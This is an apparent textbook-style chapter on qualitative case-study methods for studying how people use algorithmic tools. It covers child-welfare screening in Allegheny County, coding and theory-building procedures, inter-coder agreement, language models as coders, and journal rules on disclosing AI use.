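When a document was never written, researchers can sometimes reconstruct what it would have contained. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* for software that sorts citizens' policy proposals by theme on a Brazilian government platform with over 60,000 proposals. Misfiling a proposal is far less serious than missing a cancer, but the method would suit a diagnostic model equally well.

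The researchers collected 43 task descriptions, code changes, programming notebooks, presentations and meeting notes covering the 15 months to March 2026. They used these to list 95 requirements and criteria for judging the software and to piece together a history of 17 episodes. They then interviewed six people who had worked on the project or directed the government body behind it. The interviewer asked each person some open questions, then showed them a few episodes to confirm, complete or correct.

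Only 38 of the 95 requirements and criteria, or 40 per cent, appeared explicitly in a task description or meeting note. None of the 17 criteria for the project's success did. The interviews produced another 21, which lowers the share found in writing to about a third.

The most important unwritten requirement concerned the themes. The team first let the software group the proposals itself, and later adopted a standard government vocabulary. The director of the government body considered this vocabulary "the best parameterized one available at that moment", but not a good one. It still determined which classifications counted as correct. Citizens write their proposals in everyday language, and the study found no sign that anyone had checked the categories with them.

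Ferreira and colleagues also graded how far the interviews supported each of the 13 episodes in the final history. They did not count agreement with a leading question as support, and documents could not raise the grade. Three episodes received the top grade, and three received no grade because the interviews had hardly covered them. Readers can see from this which parts of the history depend on documents alone.

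The grades are less independent than they look because the first author was an engineer on the project, conducted all the interviews, and raised all three top grades from medium after narrowing the claims. One of those three grades depends mainly on a single participant. The researchers also had no documents from the government's side, which may be why the development team appears to have been the first to record every requirement. The evidence does not show that the classifier went into production or that anyone found it useful.

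The researchers used a language model to help review their coding and assemble the episodes. They name the model as Claude Opus 5.5, give the dates they used it, and share the prompts. A study of how caseworkers use a chatbot should report at least as much about the model behind it.

### Agreement and switching

Once a model is in use, a decision log makes it easy to count how often people agree with it, but agreement is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a model recommends either investigating or closing each of 100 referrals, and the caseworkers' final decisions match it 70 times. The caseworkers may have made many of those 70 decisions the same way without the model.

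Suppose an observer also recorded what the caseworkers thought before they saw the recommendation. Their initial judgements matched it in 60 cases, and they kept to those judgements. In the other 40, they switched to the model's recommendation 10 times. The switch rate is therefore 25 per cent (10 out of 40), although agreement is 70 per cent.

Other combinations would leave exactly the same log.

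| Initial judgements that matched the model | Initial disagreements | Switches to the model | Final agreement | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 70% | 57% |

The model changed no judgements in the first row, while in the last, caseworkers switched to the model's answer in more than half of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it. If *m* is the share of initial judgements that matched the model's and *s* is the share of the rest that caseworkers switched to match, then agreement is *m* + *s*(1 − *m*), as long as nobody changes a judgement that already matched. The log gives the agreement rate but not *m* or *s*, and many pairs of values would produce the same rate. Even more combinations are possible if some caseworkers also move away from the model's answer.

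With only 40 disagreements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a 25 per cent switch rate runs from about 14 to 40 per cent, assuming the cases resemble a random sample. A caseworker may also have switched because of a phone call she made after seeing the score. The rate doesn't show whether switching helped the child.

Some software saves a provisional decision before it displays the model's output, so it is worth asking whether the organisation's software does this. If it doesn't, the researcher can observe a sample of decisions live, or look for a time when the score changed but the cases stayed the same.

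### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Version 1 of Allegheny County's tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen was not always the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals, using data that ended in December 2017, and compared the displayed and corrected scores with screeners' decisions.

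Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of referrals for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Screeners also needed a supervisor's approval to close referrals with a certain label. They sent 66 per cent of all labelled referrals for investigation, but 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake.

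De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often recognise and override a wrong score. The log supports a slightly weaker claim, because screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing any error. They had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves, so they may have decided on that basis without giving the score much weight. The tool did have some effect. Among referrals that would have received the label if scored correctly, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But without a record of screeners' initial judgements, we can't tell when they corrected the score and when they ignored it.

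The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated families in that same band of displayed scores, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. However, the decision to offer services is another official judgement, not a measure of whether a child was in danger.

Discussions with county staff added a possible explanation that could not be found in the log. Screeners still had access to the original records and had learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. That would be a good question for a case study, because it requires comparing how the two groups read a file.

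### Race and the corrected data

The finding that Allegheny screeners narrowed a racial gap from 20 percentage points to 9 comes from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which combined the county's data with qualitative research on its workers. In April 2022, days before the researchers were to present the paper at a conference, county staff told them the data had problems. The variable identifying individual children contained errors, and the county used a different method to exclude families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the whole quantitative analysis with new files.

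| | Original analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the data after the tool's launch | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Black-white gap if the algorithm alone had decided | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black-white gap in workers' decisions | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers using the algorithm | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race survived, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

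According to the corrected figures, workers sent 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children for investigation before the tool was introduced, a gap of 7.8 points. Afterwards the gap was 7.1 points. The workers' decisions were more equal than the algorithm's would have been, but hardly more equal than their own had been before. They may have been correcting the algorithm or just deciding much as they always had.

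Workers' comments help to explain how their decisions could differ from the algorithm's. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Discounting old records would narrow the racial gap if Black families were more likely to have them. One remark can't show how many workers did this or how much difference it made.

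The qualitative research also exposed a problem with the accuracy figures. Workers did not agree that they should be predicting the tool's target, and Stapleton and colleagues compare testing them on it to "evaluating a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing". A score may also help bring about the outcome it predicts, because it can prompt an investigation that leads to a child's removal.

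The corrected analysis used recalculated scores, which sometimes differed from the scores shown on the screen. A worker who seems to have overridden a high score may have seen a lower one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the two scores were usually equal or close, so the discrepancy probably doesn't explain the main result, but a study of overrides needs the score that the worker saw.

Neither study uses data from after July 2018, and the county has since replaced that version of the model. Later research found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children, both in screening decisions and in removals from home. In their randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have led workers to reconsider a stereotype about a Black family,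 whereas Cheng and colleagues describe workers correcting the score. Both could happen in the same office if low scores reassured workers about some families while old records inflated the scores of others.

These results do not rule out problems in the models themselves. Moon and colleagues cite audits by Gerchick and colleagues and by Moreau and colleagues, which found that child-welfare models used protected attributes and racially biased features.

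### When sources conflict

Triangulation means comparing different kinds of evidence about the same matter. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if they share an origin. A hospital's web page, an interview with a manager and a newspaper article might all report that a tool is 95 per cent accurate because the figure came from the supplier's brochure each time.

When sources disagree, the researcher should first check that they describe the same thing. Many conflicts arise because one person is talking about Version 1 and another about Version 2, or because a log lists children while a manager counts families. The original Allegheny analysis included 16,053 more children than the corrected one, and asking the county's analysts how many they had counted might have revealed the problem sooner.

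If the sources still conflict, it helps to ask what each one could record. In the invented child-protection agency, the log is more reliable than memory for when a caseworker opened the score. It is poor evidence of why she closed the referral, because she picked "historical information" from a short drop-down list. Her own account is better evidence of why she closed it, though she might prefer a reason that reflects well on her. The supervisor who blames a shortage of investigators may know the staff rota well but nothing about the call to the school.

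The researcher can then take the record back to the people involved. Asking a caseworker "The log shows you opening the score at 10.44. Does that fit what you remember?" lets her correct the record without accusing her of anything. She might explain that a colleague had already read the number out to her, which no log would contain. The researcher must not show her what her supervisor said in confidence, or show the supervisor the caseworker's overrides.

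Some conflicting accounts are never resolved. In the Brazilian project, two people from different organisations each said that their side had suggested the government vocabulary. Ferreira and colleagues report both claims without deciding between them. It made little difference who was right, because their reasons for choosing the vocabulary were more informative. One wanted the best vocabulary available, and the other wanted one that would be valid for any agency.

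An unresolved conflict between sources matters more when the conclusion depends on it. Suppose loan officers say that they ignore the score, but approvals in the log rise sharply just above the cut-off. The officers may be wrong about how they decide, or a rule elsewhere in the software may send applications below the cut-off to another team. The researcher needs to check for such a rule before writing that the officers defer to the model.

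## Building theory from notes and transcripts

By the end of fieldwork, a researcher may have a thousand pages of notes, transcripts and records but no explanation. Eisenhardt calls analysis the most difficult and "least codified" part of building theory from cases. Published studies usually describe the site and data at length but the analysis only briefly, so readers can't easily see where the conclusions came from. In *A Curated Debate* (Gioia, Corley and colleagues, 2022), the management scholar Ann Langley recalls reading the 1967 book that introduced grounded theory, by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, when she was a doctoral student in the 1980s. She found their way of getting from data to theory "magical, but extremely foggy".

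### Codes, comparisons and memos

In grounded theory, researchers analyse material while they are still collecting it, and use each round of analysis to decide what to look for next. They begin with open coding, labelling each passage with what is happening in it, without a fixed list of labels.

In one note, a caseworker meant to close a referral about a five-year-old, saw a score of 17, said "Oh" and rang the school. A researcher might label parts of this note "forming a view before looking", "being surprised by the score" and "checking with someone outside". Labels for actions tend to be more useful than labels for topics such as "trust", which could apply to half the notes and would not separate one event from another.

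Constant comparison means comparing each newly labelled passage with earlier ones that have the same label. Suppose a second caseworker also rings a school after seeing a high score. She asks only whether the child is in class today, writes down the answer and closes the referral. Both passages have the label "checking with someone outside", but the first caseworker seems to have wanted information, while the second seems to have wanted something to put in the file. The researcher could split the label in two and watch more phone calls to see whether the difference holds.

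Researchers write such ideas down in memos, dated notes to themselves. An invented example reads: "12 March. Two kinds of phone call? The second was just before an override. Do people make that kind only at 16 and above, when they need a signature? Sit with her again on Thursday." Eisenhardt advises writing down whatever impressions occur, because it is hard to know which will be useful later. She also suggests asking, "How does this case differ from the last?"

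### How the radiology codes became concepts

Lebovitz and colleagues used this approach in their study of three radiology departments. Through open coding in the first few months, they noticed how often radiologists expressed doubt, asked questions and double-checked their work, and how much confusion the AI results caused. They then collected more material on both subjects.

Next they looked at what happened after a radiologist opened the tool. Their labels included "pausing to consider AI results", "updating original diagnosis" and "quickly disregarding AI results", which stay close to what an observer could see. Other labels, such as "guessing factors behind AI output", led them to connect the radiologists' frustration to the tool's opacity.

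But radiologists in all three departments were frustrated, and only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the results. The researchers looked for differences between the tools but found mostly similarities. They then mapped each kind of diagnosis step by step, noting what raised doubts and how radiologists examined the evidence. They also compared senior and junior radiologists because of earlier research on how professionals adopt technology, but both groups used the tools in much the same way. After further analysis, they arrived at the concept of "AI interrogation practices" and used it to explain the difference between what they call engaged and unengaged augmentation.

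The concepts of engaged and unengaged augmentation came only partly from the notes. The article also draws on earlier research about how experts collaborate, including a 2005 study by Levina, one of its three authors, which distinguished challenging a colleague's input from ignoring it. The two concepts look much like that distinction applied to software. Borrowing it was reasonable, but the concepts are less independent of earlier theory than the phrase "grounded theory" might suggest.

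The final step also lost some detail, because the term "unengaged augmentation" covers both ignoring the tool's input and accepting it without much reflection. Comparing passages of each kind would have given good reason to name them separately.

### Gioia's data structure

The management scholar Dennis Gioia developed a procedure for showing readers how a researcher moved from quotations to concepts. *Seeking Qualitative Rigor in Inductive Research* (Gioia, Corley and Hamilton, 2013) presents it as a way to make inductive studies more rigorous without losing their capacity for discovery. The researcher first groups passages under first-order concepts in participants' own terms, then connects these through more abstract second-order themes, a distinction adapted from Van Maanen. The researcher next gathers the themes under a few aggregate dimensions, producing a chart called a data structure.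 Finally, the researcher builds a model of how the themes and dimensions relate.

The procedure suits a study of how people in one setting understand their work, especially when interviews are the main evidence. Gioia assumes that people at work know what they are doing and why, and can explain it. A suitable subject would be how loan consultants at Main Finance changed their view of their profession.

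The six quotations below are invented. The speakers are caseworkers at the child-protection agency where a supervisor, here called Dawn, must sign any override of a score of 16 or more.

| Quotation | First-order concept | Second-order theme | Aggregate dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a history score. It's Mum's childhood, not this week." | It's a "history score" | Treating the score as out of date | Relying on one's own knowledge |
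| "Gran moved in on Sunday. The computer doesn't know that." | The computer doesn't know the latest | Treating the score as out of date | Relying on one's own knowledge |
| "I ring the school, then I look at the number." | Looking at the number last | Forming a view first | Relying on one's own knowledge |
| "If I look first, I only see what it sees." | Not wanting to see only what it sees | Forming a view first | Relying on one's own knowledge |
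| "Fifteen is my decision. Sixteen means finding Dawn." | Sixteen means finding Dawn | Weighing the cost of disagreeing | Answering for the decision |
| "If he gets hurt, they'll ask why I went against it." | They'll ask why | Weighing the cost of disagreeing | Answering for the decision |

Another researcher might group the passages differently. The caseworker who says "Fifteen is my decision" could be talking about ownership rather than inconvenience, and her remark might then belong under a new theme. A real data structure would need many more passages to support each entry. The researcher should also keep a list of quotations that fit no theme, such as one from a caseworker who thinks the score is usually right.

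### Why the diagram is not yet a theory

Davide Ravasi, who has used Gioia's procedure in at least seven papers, writes in *A Curated Debate* that a theory consists of concepts and an explanation of how they are related. The table above has only the concepts. Gioia compares a data structure to a snapshot and the finished model to a motion picture.

At least two theories fit the six quotations. In one, caseworkers form their own view, look at the score, and discount it if it seems to come from old records. They then decide whether the disagreement is worth a trip to Dawn's office. In the other, they override the score and close a referral for another reason, perhaps because the agency is short of investigators. They justify the override afterwards by calling the score a "history score", because Dawn accepts that explanation.

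If the agency stopped requiring signatures, the first theory predicts that caseworkers would keep discounting "history scores", while the second predicts that they would have much less reason to use the phrase. To test this, the researcher could visit a team that doesn't need signatures, or note whether caseworkers start to talk about history before or after they have decided.

Ravasi describes moving from a chart to a model by defining each concept in his working tables, sketching possible links between the concepts and adding short explanations of the links beside the evidence. Later he merges these pieces into a draft of the theory. His working tables contain all the relevant evidence, and he publishes shortened versions. Researchers who skip this analysis and pick out quotations at the end to support a model they already like may produce a similar-looking table.

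The order of an article can also mislead readers about how its theory developed. Gioia now often presents the model before the findings because he thinks people understand evidence better when they have a framework for it. This helps readers, but it reverses the order in which an inductive researcher is supposed to have worked.

### Eisenhardt's comparison of cases

Eisenhardt's procedure fits a study of several cases that differ in some outcome. A researcher might study four child-protection agencies that use the same model, two where caseworkers often override high scores and two where they rarely do. The researcher would look for an explanation of this difference that someone could test in a fifth agency.

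The researcher first writes up each agency separately, so as to notice what is peculiar to each before looking for a general pattern. There is no standard format for these write-ups. Henry Mintzberg and Alexandra McHugh, for example, compiled a 383-page history of the National Film Board of Canada.

The comparison between cases comes next, and Eisenhardt thinks researchers need protection from their own habits here. People jump to conclusions from limited data, and vivid stories and high-ranking interviewees influence them too much. She suggests several ways of forcing a fresh look:

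- Sort the cases by one characteristic after another. In a study of strategic decisions, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found no clear pattern when they grouped firms by size, but important ones when they grouped them by performance.
- Take two cases and list every similarity and difference. The power of chief executives had dominated Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's first impressions of the firms. Comparing pairs led them to see that the speed of decisions was equally important.
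- Divide the material by source, so that one researcher analyses the observations and another the interviews, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

The researcher then drafts propositions and defines their constructs, the concepts to be measured. To study the power of chief executives, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois drew up a table of eight firms with descriptions of each executive's personality, questionnaire scores and quotations from colleagues. A table arranged by case suits this work better than a Gioia data structure, which doesn't show whether all the evidence for a theme came from one firm.

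Researchers have to check each proposition in every case, not against an average. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois first proposed that political coalitions among executives have stable memberships, but one firm didn't fit, and its executive team turned out to be new. After finding the same thing in another case, they changed the proposition to say that coalitions become more stable over time.

For the four agencies, a first proposition might be that caseworkers override high scores more often when they can phone schools, because schools give them information the model doesn't have. If one agency has good telephone access but few overrides, the researcher may find that its supervisor takes two days to sign anything. The researcher can then add "unless overriding is slow" to the proposition, but the revised version needs support from a case that did not suggest it, because anyone can make a theory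 fit known cases by adding exceptions.

Eisenhardt also recommends looking for published findings that conflict with the new theory. She and Bourgeois found that centralised power led to office politics, whereas earlier research had blamed decentralised power. They concluded that both extremes frustrate executives, who then pursue their own interests. Eisenhardt acknowledges two common weaknesses in theories built this way. They may include too much detail, because researchers try to use everything they have collected, and they may apply only in narrow circumstances.

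### Langley's strategies for change over time

Some questions are about a sequence of events. A director who learns that experienced teams override more often still doesn't know how a team gets from following the score to questioning it. In 1999 Langley set out seven strategies for analysing such processes, which researchers can combine:

- Narrative: write a detailed chronological account.
- Quantification: put events into categories and count them, as Barley did with decisions about CT scans.
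- Alternate templates: interpret the same events through several theories. Lynne Markus did this in 1983 with a case of computer implementation.
- Grounded theory: build concepts from the events, as described above.
- Visual mapping: draw events and decisions on a timeline, with arrows for the connections.
- Temporal bracketing: divide the period into phases at points where something clearly changed, then compare them.
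- Comparative cases: compare how the process unfolded in different places.

Temporal bracketing is especially useful for studying a model in use. Suppose the child-protection agency began requiring signatures only after its model had been running for four months. The table shows an invented analysis of the first 18 months.

| Phase | What changed at the start | What caseworkers did | High-scoring referrals closed | What followed |
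|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4 | The model went live | Glanced at the score after deciding | 40% | Managers worried that staff were ignoring the model |
| Months 5–11 | Managers required a signature for overrides | Rang schools for evidence, and discussed difficult scores with Dawn | 12% | Dawn spent most mornings reading files |
| Months 12–18 | Dawn began to sign without reading | Wrote "history" on the form | 40% | Managers believed that the check was working |

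The closure rate was the same in the first and last phases, so comparing the launch with the end of the study would have shown no change. By the last phase, however, caseworkers had learned which word would get them a signature. The phases also help explain one another, because the managers' response to the first phase created the workload that undermined their rule.

This strategy depends on dated evidence, such as notes, emails or interviews from each phase. The boundaries between phases should also match a change at the agency. If the researcher puts a boundary wherever the override rate moves, the phases are bound to look different.

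Langley's ideas are now so familiar that researchers can cite them without thinking. *Tracing Ideas From Langley (1999)* (Lerman, Mmbaga and Smith, 2022) reviews 176 articles to see how researchers have used them, and warns that accepted methods can become "mindlessly applied and distorted".

### Abduction: starting from a surprise

None of these procedures fully explains where a new idea comes from. Ravasi insists that building a model is a method rather than magic, but accepts that it involves a "conceptual leap". Many researchers call that leap abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It means starting from a surprising observation and proposing an explanation that, if true, would make it unsurprising.

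A researcher who reads 50 files in which caseworkers overrode a score of 18 can conclude by induction that they often do so, but won't learn why by reading more files of the same kind.

Suppose the files show that caseworkers override a third of scores of 18 and hardly any scores of 16. This is odd, because 18 is the stronger warning and both need a signature. Perhaps most families who score 18 have long records, which the team considers out of date, while a 16 usually reflects something recent. In that case, caseworkers should also override a 16 when the family has a long record and nothing new has happened. The researcher can check those files. If caseworkers investigated most of these families, the explanation is probably wrong and the researcher needs another.

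Scholars disagree about how much the word "abduction" covers. In their 2013 article, Gioia and colleagues define it as considering data and theory "in tandem". Jacqueline Mees-Buss, Rebecca Piekkari and Catherine Welch argue in *A Curated Debate* that Gioia and colleagues misread the work they cite. Mees-Buss and colleagues follow Van Maanen, who describes abduction as repeated attempts to explain puzzling findings that existing theory cannot account for.

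Van Maanen's stricter definition is more useful because readers can check whether an article meets it. The article should state what the puzzle was and which explanations the researchers rejected. Almost any researcher who reads theory during fieldwork could meet the looser definition. Lebovitz and colleagues call their analysis grounded theory, but it meets Van Maanen's definition well. They were puzzled that similar tools had such different effects, and they ruled out seniority and attitudes before settling on how radiologists checked the results as the explanation.

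Abduction produces a candidate explanation, and several candidates may fit the same surprising finding. For instance, the amount of time radiologists had could also help explain the difference between the departments.

### The dispute over templates

Mees-Buss, Piekkari and Welch reviewed qualitative studies in leading management journals and found that Gioia's approach had become the dominant way of presenting an analysis. They say researchers are often told to use it if they want to publish. Langley thinks she may have contributed to this. In a 2011 chapter, she and Chahrazad Abdallah called Gioia's and Eisenhardt's methods "templates" and also described two less codified approaches. She later found that people were circulating an electronic copy without the sections on the less codified approaches.

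Critics fear that templates let researchers fill in boxes instead of interpreting their data. *To discard or to ado(a)pt?*, a paper on the dispute, reports complaints that templates serve as "technical fixes" and turn researchers into "glorified reporters".

Mees-Buss and her co-authors object more specifically to the tight connection that the Gioia method keeps between what interviewees say and the researcher's themes. They think this leaves out whatever people don't express, including power struggles and assumptions so familiar that nobody mentions them. The method also favours interviews over observation. They recommend a return to hermeneutics, a tradition in which interpreters place what people say in a wider context and keep questioning both those accounts and their own.

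In the six quotations, none of the caseworkers mentions who set the cut-off at 16, because they take it for granted. A researcher could therefore fill in every box in the table carefully without asking who set it.

The sociologist David Silverman objects to treating interviews as direct reports of experience. He argues that interviewees skilfully construct accounts that protect their moral standing. A caseworker who says "they'll ask why I went against it" may be describing a real fear, but she is also presenting herself to the researcher as a conscientious person under pressure.

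Gioia replies that he never meant his method to be a template and dislikes seeing people use it as a cookbook. He developed it because reviewers had justly complained that qualitative studies were too impressionistic. He says he doesn't mind how researchers present their evidence, as long as they present it. He also accuses his critics of "academic arrogance" and asks who gets to define reality if researchers may decide what is really going on. He would let researchers offer their own interpretation as long as they also report how participants see things. Mees-Buss and her co-authors answer that they don't rank the researcher above the participants, since they consider every interpretation fallible.

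Gioia is right that showing the evidence matters, and his procedure allows a researcher to ask about the cut-off. But his assumption that people can explain what they do is weaker when a model is involved. The caseworker knows a great deal about families and about Dawn, but she cannot see how the software calculated the 18, and she may be wrong about how much it influenced her. The researcher therefore also needs notes and logs. Ravasi similarly observes that accounts sometimes make sense only after the researcher has tracked actions and events.

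Ravasi wants more templates because he thinks they teach newcomers how to analyse data. The problem, in his view, is copying a finished chart without doing the analysis behind it. In *What is the Eisenhardt Method really*, Eisenhardt (2021) recalls that she too was writing for beginners in her 1989 article, which she meant for first-time case researchers, including herself. Karen Locke, Martha Feldman and Karen Golden-Biddle suggest a more demanding standard, arguing that rigour depends on whether each step of an analysis makes sense given the previous ones. Readers can apply this standard to any study, with or without a data structure.

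### Do two coders agree?

Some researchers test their coding by having a second person do it independently. For example, two coders might read the same 100 excerpts and decide whether the label "forming a view first" applies to each.

| | Second coder applies the label | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder applies the label | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
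| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 excerpts, so their observed agreement is 0.85. But they would have agreed on many excerpts even if each had applied the label at random, at the rate they actually used it: 30 per cent for the first coder and 25 per cent for the second. Both would then apply it to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the excerpts and both would leave it off 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60.

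Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", but these boundaries are only conventions. Even here, only 20 of the 35 excerpts that received the label got it from both coders.

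Kappa also depends on how common a label is. If both coders had applied the label to 2 excerpts, the first alone to 8, the second alone to 7 and neither to 83, they would still have agreed on 85. But chance agreement would be 0.828 and kappa only about 0.13, and 83 of the 85 agreements would be on excerpts neither had labelled. Researchers should therefore report the four counts and a separate kappa for each label, because an average can hide a label that coders apply inconsistently.

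Some interpretivists reject kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, altogether. If researchers create meanings through interpretation, two people who read a passage differently may both have understood something, and training them to agree could remove the more interesting reading. Kappa also requires fixed definitions, but labels change during an inductive analysis. And two coders can agree because they made the same mistake.

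As with saturation, these objections are stronger for an interpretive concept such as "inherited risk" than for a count. If a researcher reports that caseworkers formed a view first in 30 of 100 decisions, readers need to know whether someone else would have counted about 30. In either case, the 15 excerpts on which the coders disagreed are worth discussing. One coder may have counted a caseworker's passing guess as a view when the other didn't.

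Eisenhardt also sees value in disagreement, although her approach is positivist. She writes that a team can be more confident in a finding when its members' perceptions match, and that conflicting perceptions keep the team from settling on an explanation too early.

### Language models as coders

Researchers have begun to give some of this work to language models. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) compares the models with human experts. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) gives figures for a similar comparison, in which five people and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, each coded 903 written answers to six open questions in a survey of European PhD students.

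In inductive coding, each coder invents their own labels, so one person's "money worries" might be another's "funding", which makes kappa hard to use. The researchers instead used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two coders agree, across all pairs of answers, on whether a pair belongs in the same group. It corrects for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and a score near 0 means agreement no better than chance.

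Agreement between the people and the model was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for broader themes. The human results agreed with one another at 0.68, and the model's results at 0.76. The model was therefore almost as close to the people as they were to one another, at least for codes. Agreement varied widely between questions and was low where the people or the model had been inconsistent.

This is encouraging for sorting large numbers of survey answers, but it is weaker evidence about field notes, which may depend on who was in the room and what happened the week before. The lower figure for themes also matters because themes require more interpretation. A model given the caseworkers' transcripts could easily group every mention of a "history score" together, but it might not distinguish a caseworker who uses the phrase before deciding from one who uses it afterwards.

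*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) develops a framework in which a person and a model code data together. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) examines AI coders that debate their differences. Consensus among copies of one model would be weak evidence, though, because the copies are likely to share blind spots.

The strongest argument for using a model is scale. A researcher who has clearly defined "forming a view first" from 30 transcripts could have a model apply the definition to 5,000 case notes, then code a random sample by hand to estimate the model's errors. A model can also search a large archive for passages that contradict the researcher's explanation, though it may miss some. The researcher can then check each one in context.

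Errors are a bigger problem if they affect some groups more than others. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis in Applied Health Services* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title reports that models match people in "some hermeneutic tasks", and a 2023 paper whose title warns of "serious bias". If a model misreads caseworkers who speak English as a second language more often than their colleagues, the results could show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. The hand-coded sample should therefore be large enough to compare error rates between groups.

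The most important argument against delegating the coding to a model is that researchers change their minds while they code. Locke, Feldman and Golden-Biddle give the example of Connie Gersick's study of project teams. Gersick started by asking what makes groups effective, and through repeated coding she developed a theory of how teams organise their work around a project's midpoint. A model asked to code for effectiveness might have done so accurately without prompting anyone to change the question.

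Transcripts about child protection contain details that participants and families may not have agreed to share with a software company. The researcher needs either permission to share them or a model that runs on the university's own computers.

### What journals allow

*Administrative Science Quarterly*, the journal that published Barley's study of CT scanners, issued guidance on the use of AI in March 2026. According to ASQ (2026), using AI to code text into categories that researchers have derived deductively "may make sense", but relying on it to analyse and interpret qualitative data inductively or abductively "undermines critical processes of theorizing". Authors must disclose their use of AI when they submit an article, and they remain responsible for everything in it.

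The guidance's claim that generative AI fabricates when it encounters something it doesn't know is too sweeping, since models can also look things up or express uncertainty. But as Gersick's example shows, the case for leaving interpretation to people does not depend on that claim. It is harder to decide how much a model should help with analysis. Asking a model to find passages that contradict a theory helps with abductive analysis while leaving the analysis itself to the researcher, but the guidance does not discuss this use. The journal expects to revise its advice as the technology changes.

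Reviewers face stricter rules. They may use AI to improve the language or structure of a review, but not to read or summarise the article or to generate feedback. The journal's owner, Cornell University, and its publisher, Sage, prohibit reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Other fields are working out their own standards, and *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) proposes guidelines for software engineering research.

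A disclosure of AI use is most useful when it names the tasks. In an April 2026 letter in *Organization Science*, which published the radiology study, the editors Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) state that Claude Code helped write their data-processing and analysis scripts, and that they reviewed all the code. They also used Claude to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing. This detail lets readers decide whether the outline was a minor convenience or part of the argument, which they could not do if the editors had written only that they "used AI tools". Researchers who use a model to code notes or transcripts should be at least as specific and also report the model's version, the prompts and the results of the hand-coded check.

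## Judging what a case study supports

A researcher who reports every method openly can still claim too much. For example, the sentence "Caseworkers override high scores because they consider them out of date" describes what caseworkers did, what the scores meant to them, and why they overrode the scores. Because the sentence names no agency, it also implies that caseworkers elsewhere do the same. These four claims need different evidence, and a study may support only some of them.

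| Claim | Example from the invented child-protection agency | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Caseworkers closed a third of the referrals that scored 18 | Logs or observation covering every decision in a stated period, or a fair sample of them |
| What it meant to them | They regarded many high scores as "history scores" | Interviews and everyday talk, including from people who see the scores differently |
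| Why it happened | They closed these referrals because the scores reflected old records | The order of events, and cases where rival explanations predict something else |
| Whether it happens elsewhere | Caseworkers in other agencies do the same | Evidence from other agencies, or good reason to think the same causes operate there |

The Urbanside radiology study, for example, is strong on what radiologists did but weaker on why only the lung specialists regularly used their tool.

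### Finding a cause in one case

Statistical researchers usually look for an average effect. Bennett, in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, gives the example of smoking, which raises the rate of lung cancer in a large group. A doctor can't tell from this whether smoking caused one patient's cancer. Case researchers, by contrast, may discover why a caseworker closed one referral without learning how often caseworkers close referrals for that reason.

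To explain a single case, researchers use process tracing, which means looking within the case for evidence that separates one explanation from another. Bennett describes the reasoning as Bayesian. The researcher starts with a degree of belief in each explanation, then changes it according to how much better one explanation predicts the evidence:

updated odds = initial odds × (chance of the evidence under explanation A ÷ chance of the evidence under explanation B)

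Suppose a caseworker closed a referral either because no investigator was free (A) or because the school reassured her (B), and the researcher initially thinks these equally likely. The staff rota shows a shortage that week. The researcher would expect to find a shortage 90 per cent of the time under A and 60 per cent under B, so the odds in favour of A rise from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. The researcher then finds a message the caseworker sent before ringing the school: "Nobody free till Monday, closing this one." In a week with a shortage, such a message might turn up 20 per cent of the time under A but only 1 per cent under B. The odds rise to 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent.

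These percentages are guesses, and the calculation ignores any third explanation. But it shows why one dated message can be stronger evidence than several interviews in which people mention the shortage, since they might well mention it whichever explanation was right.

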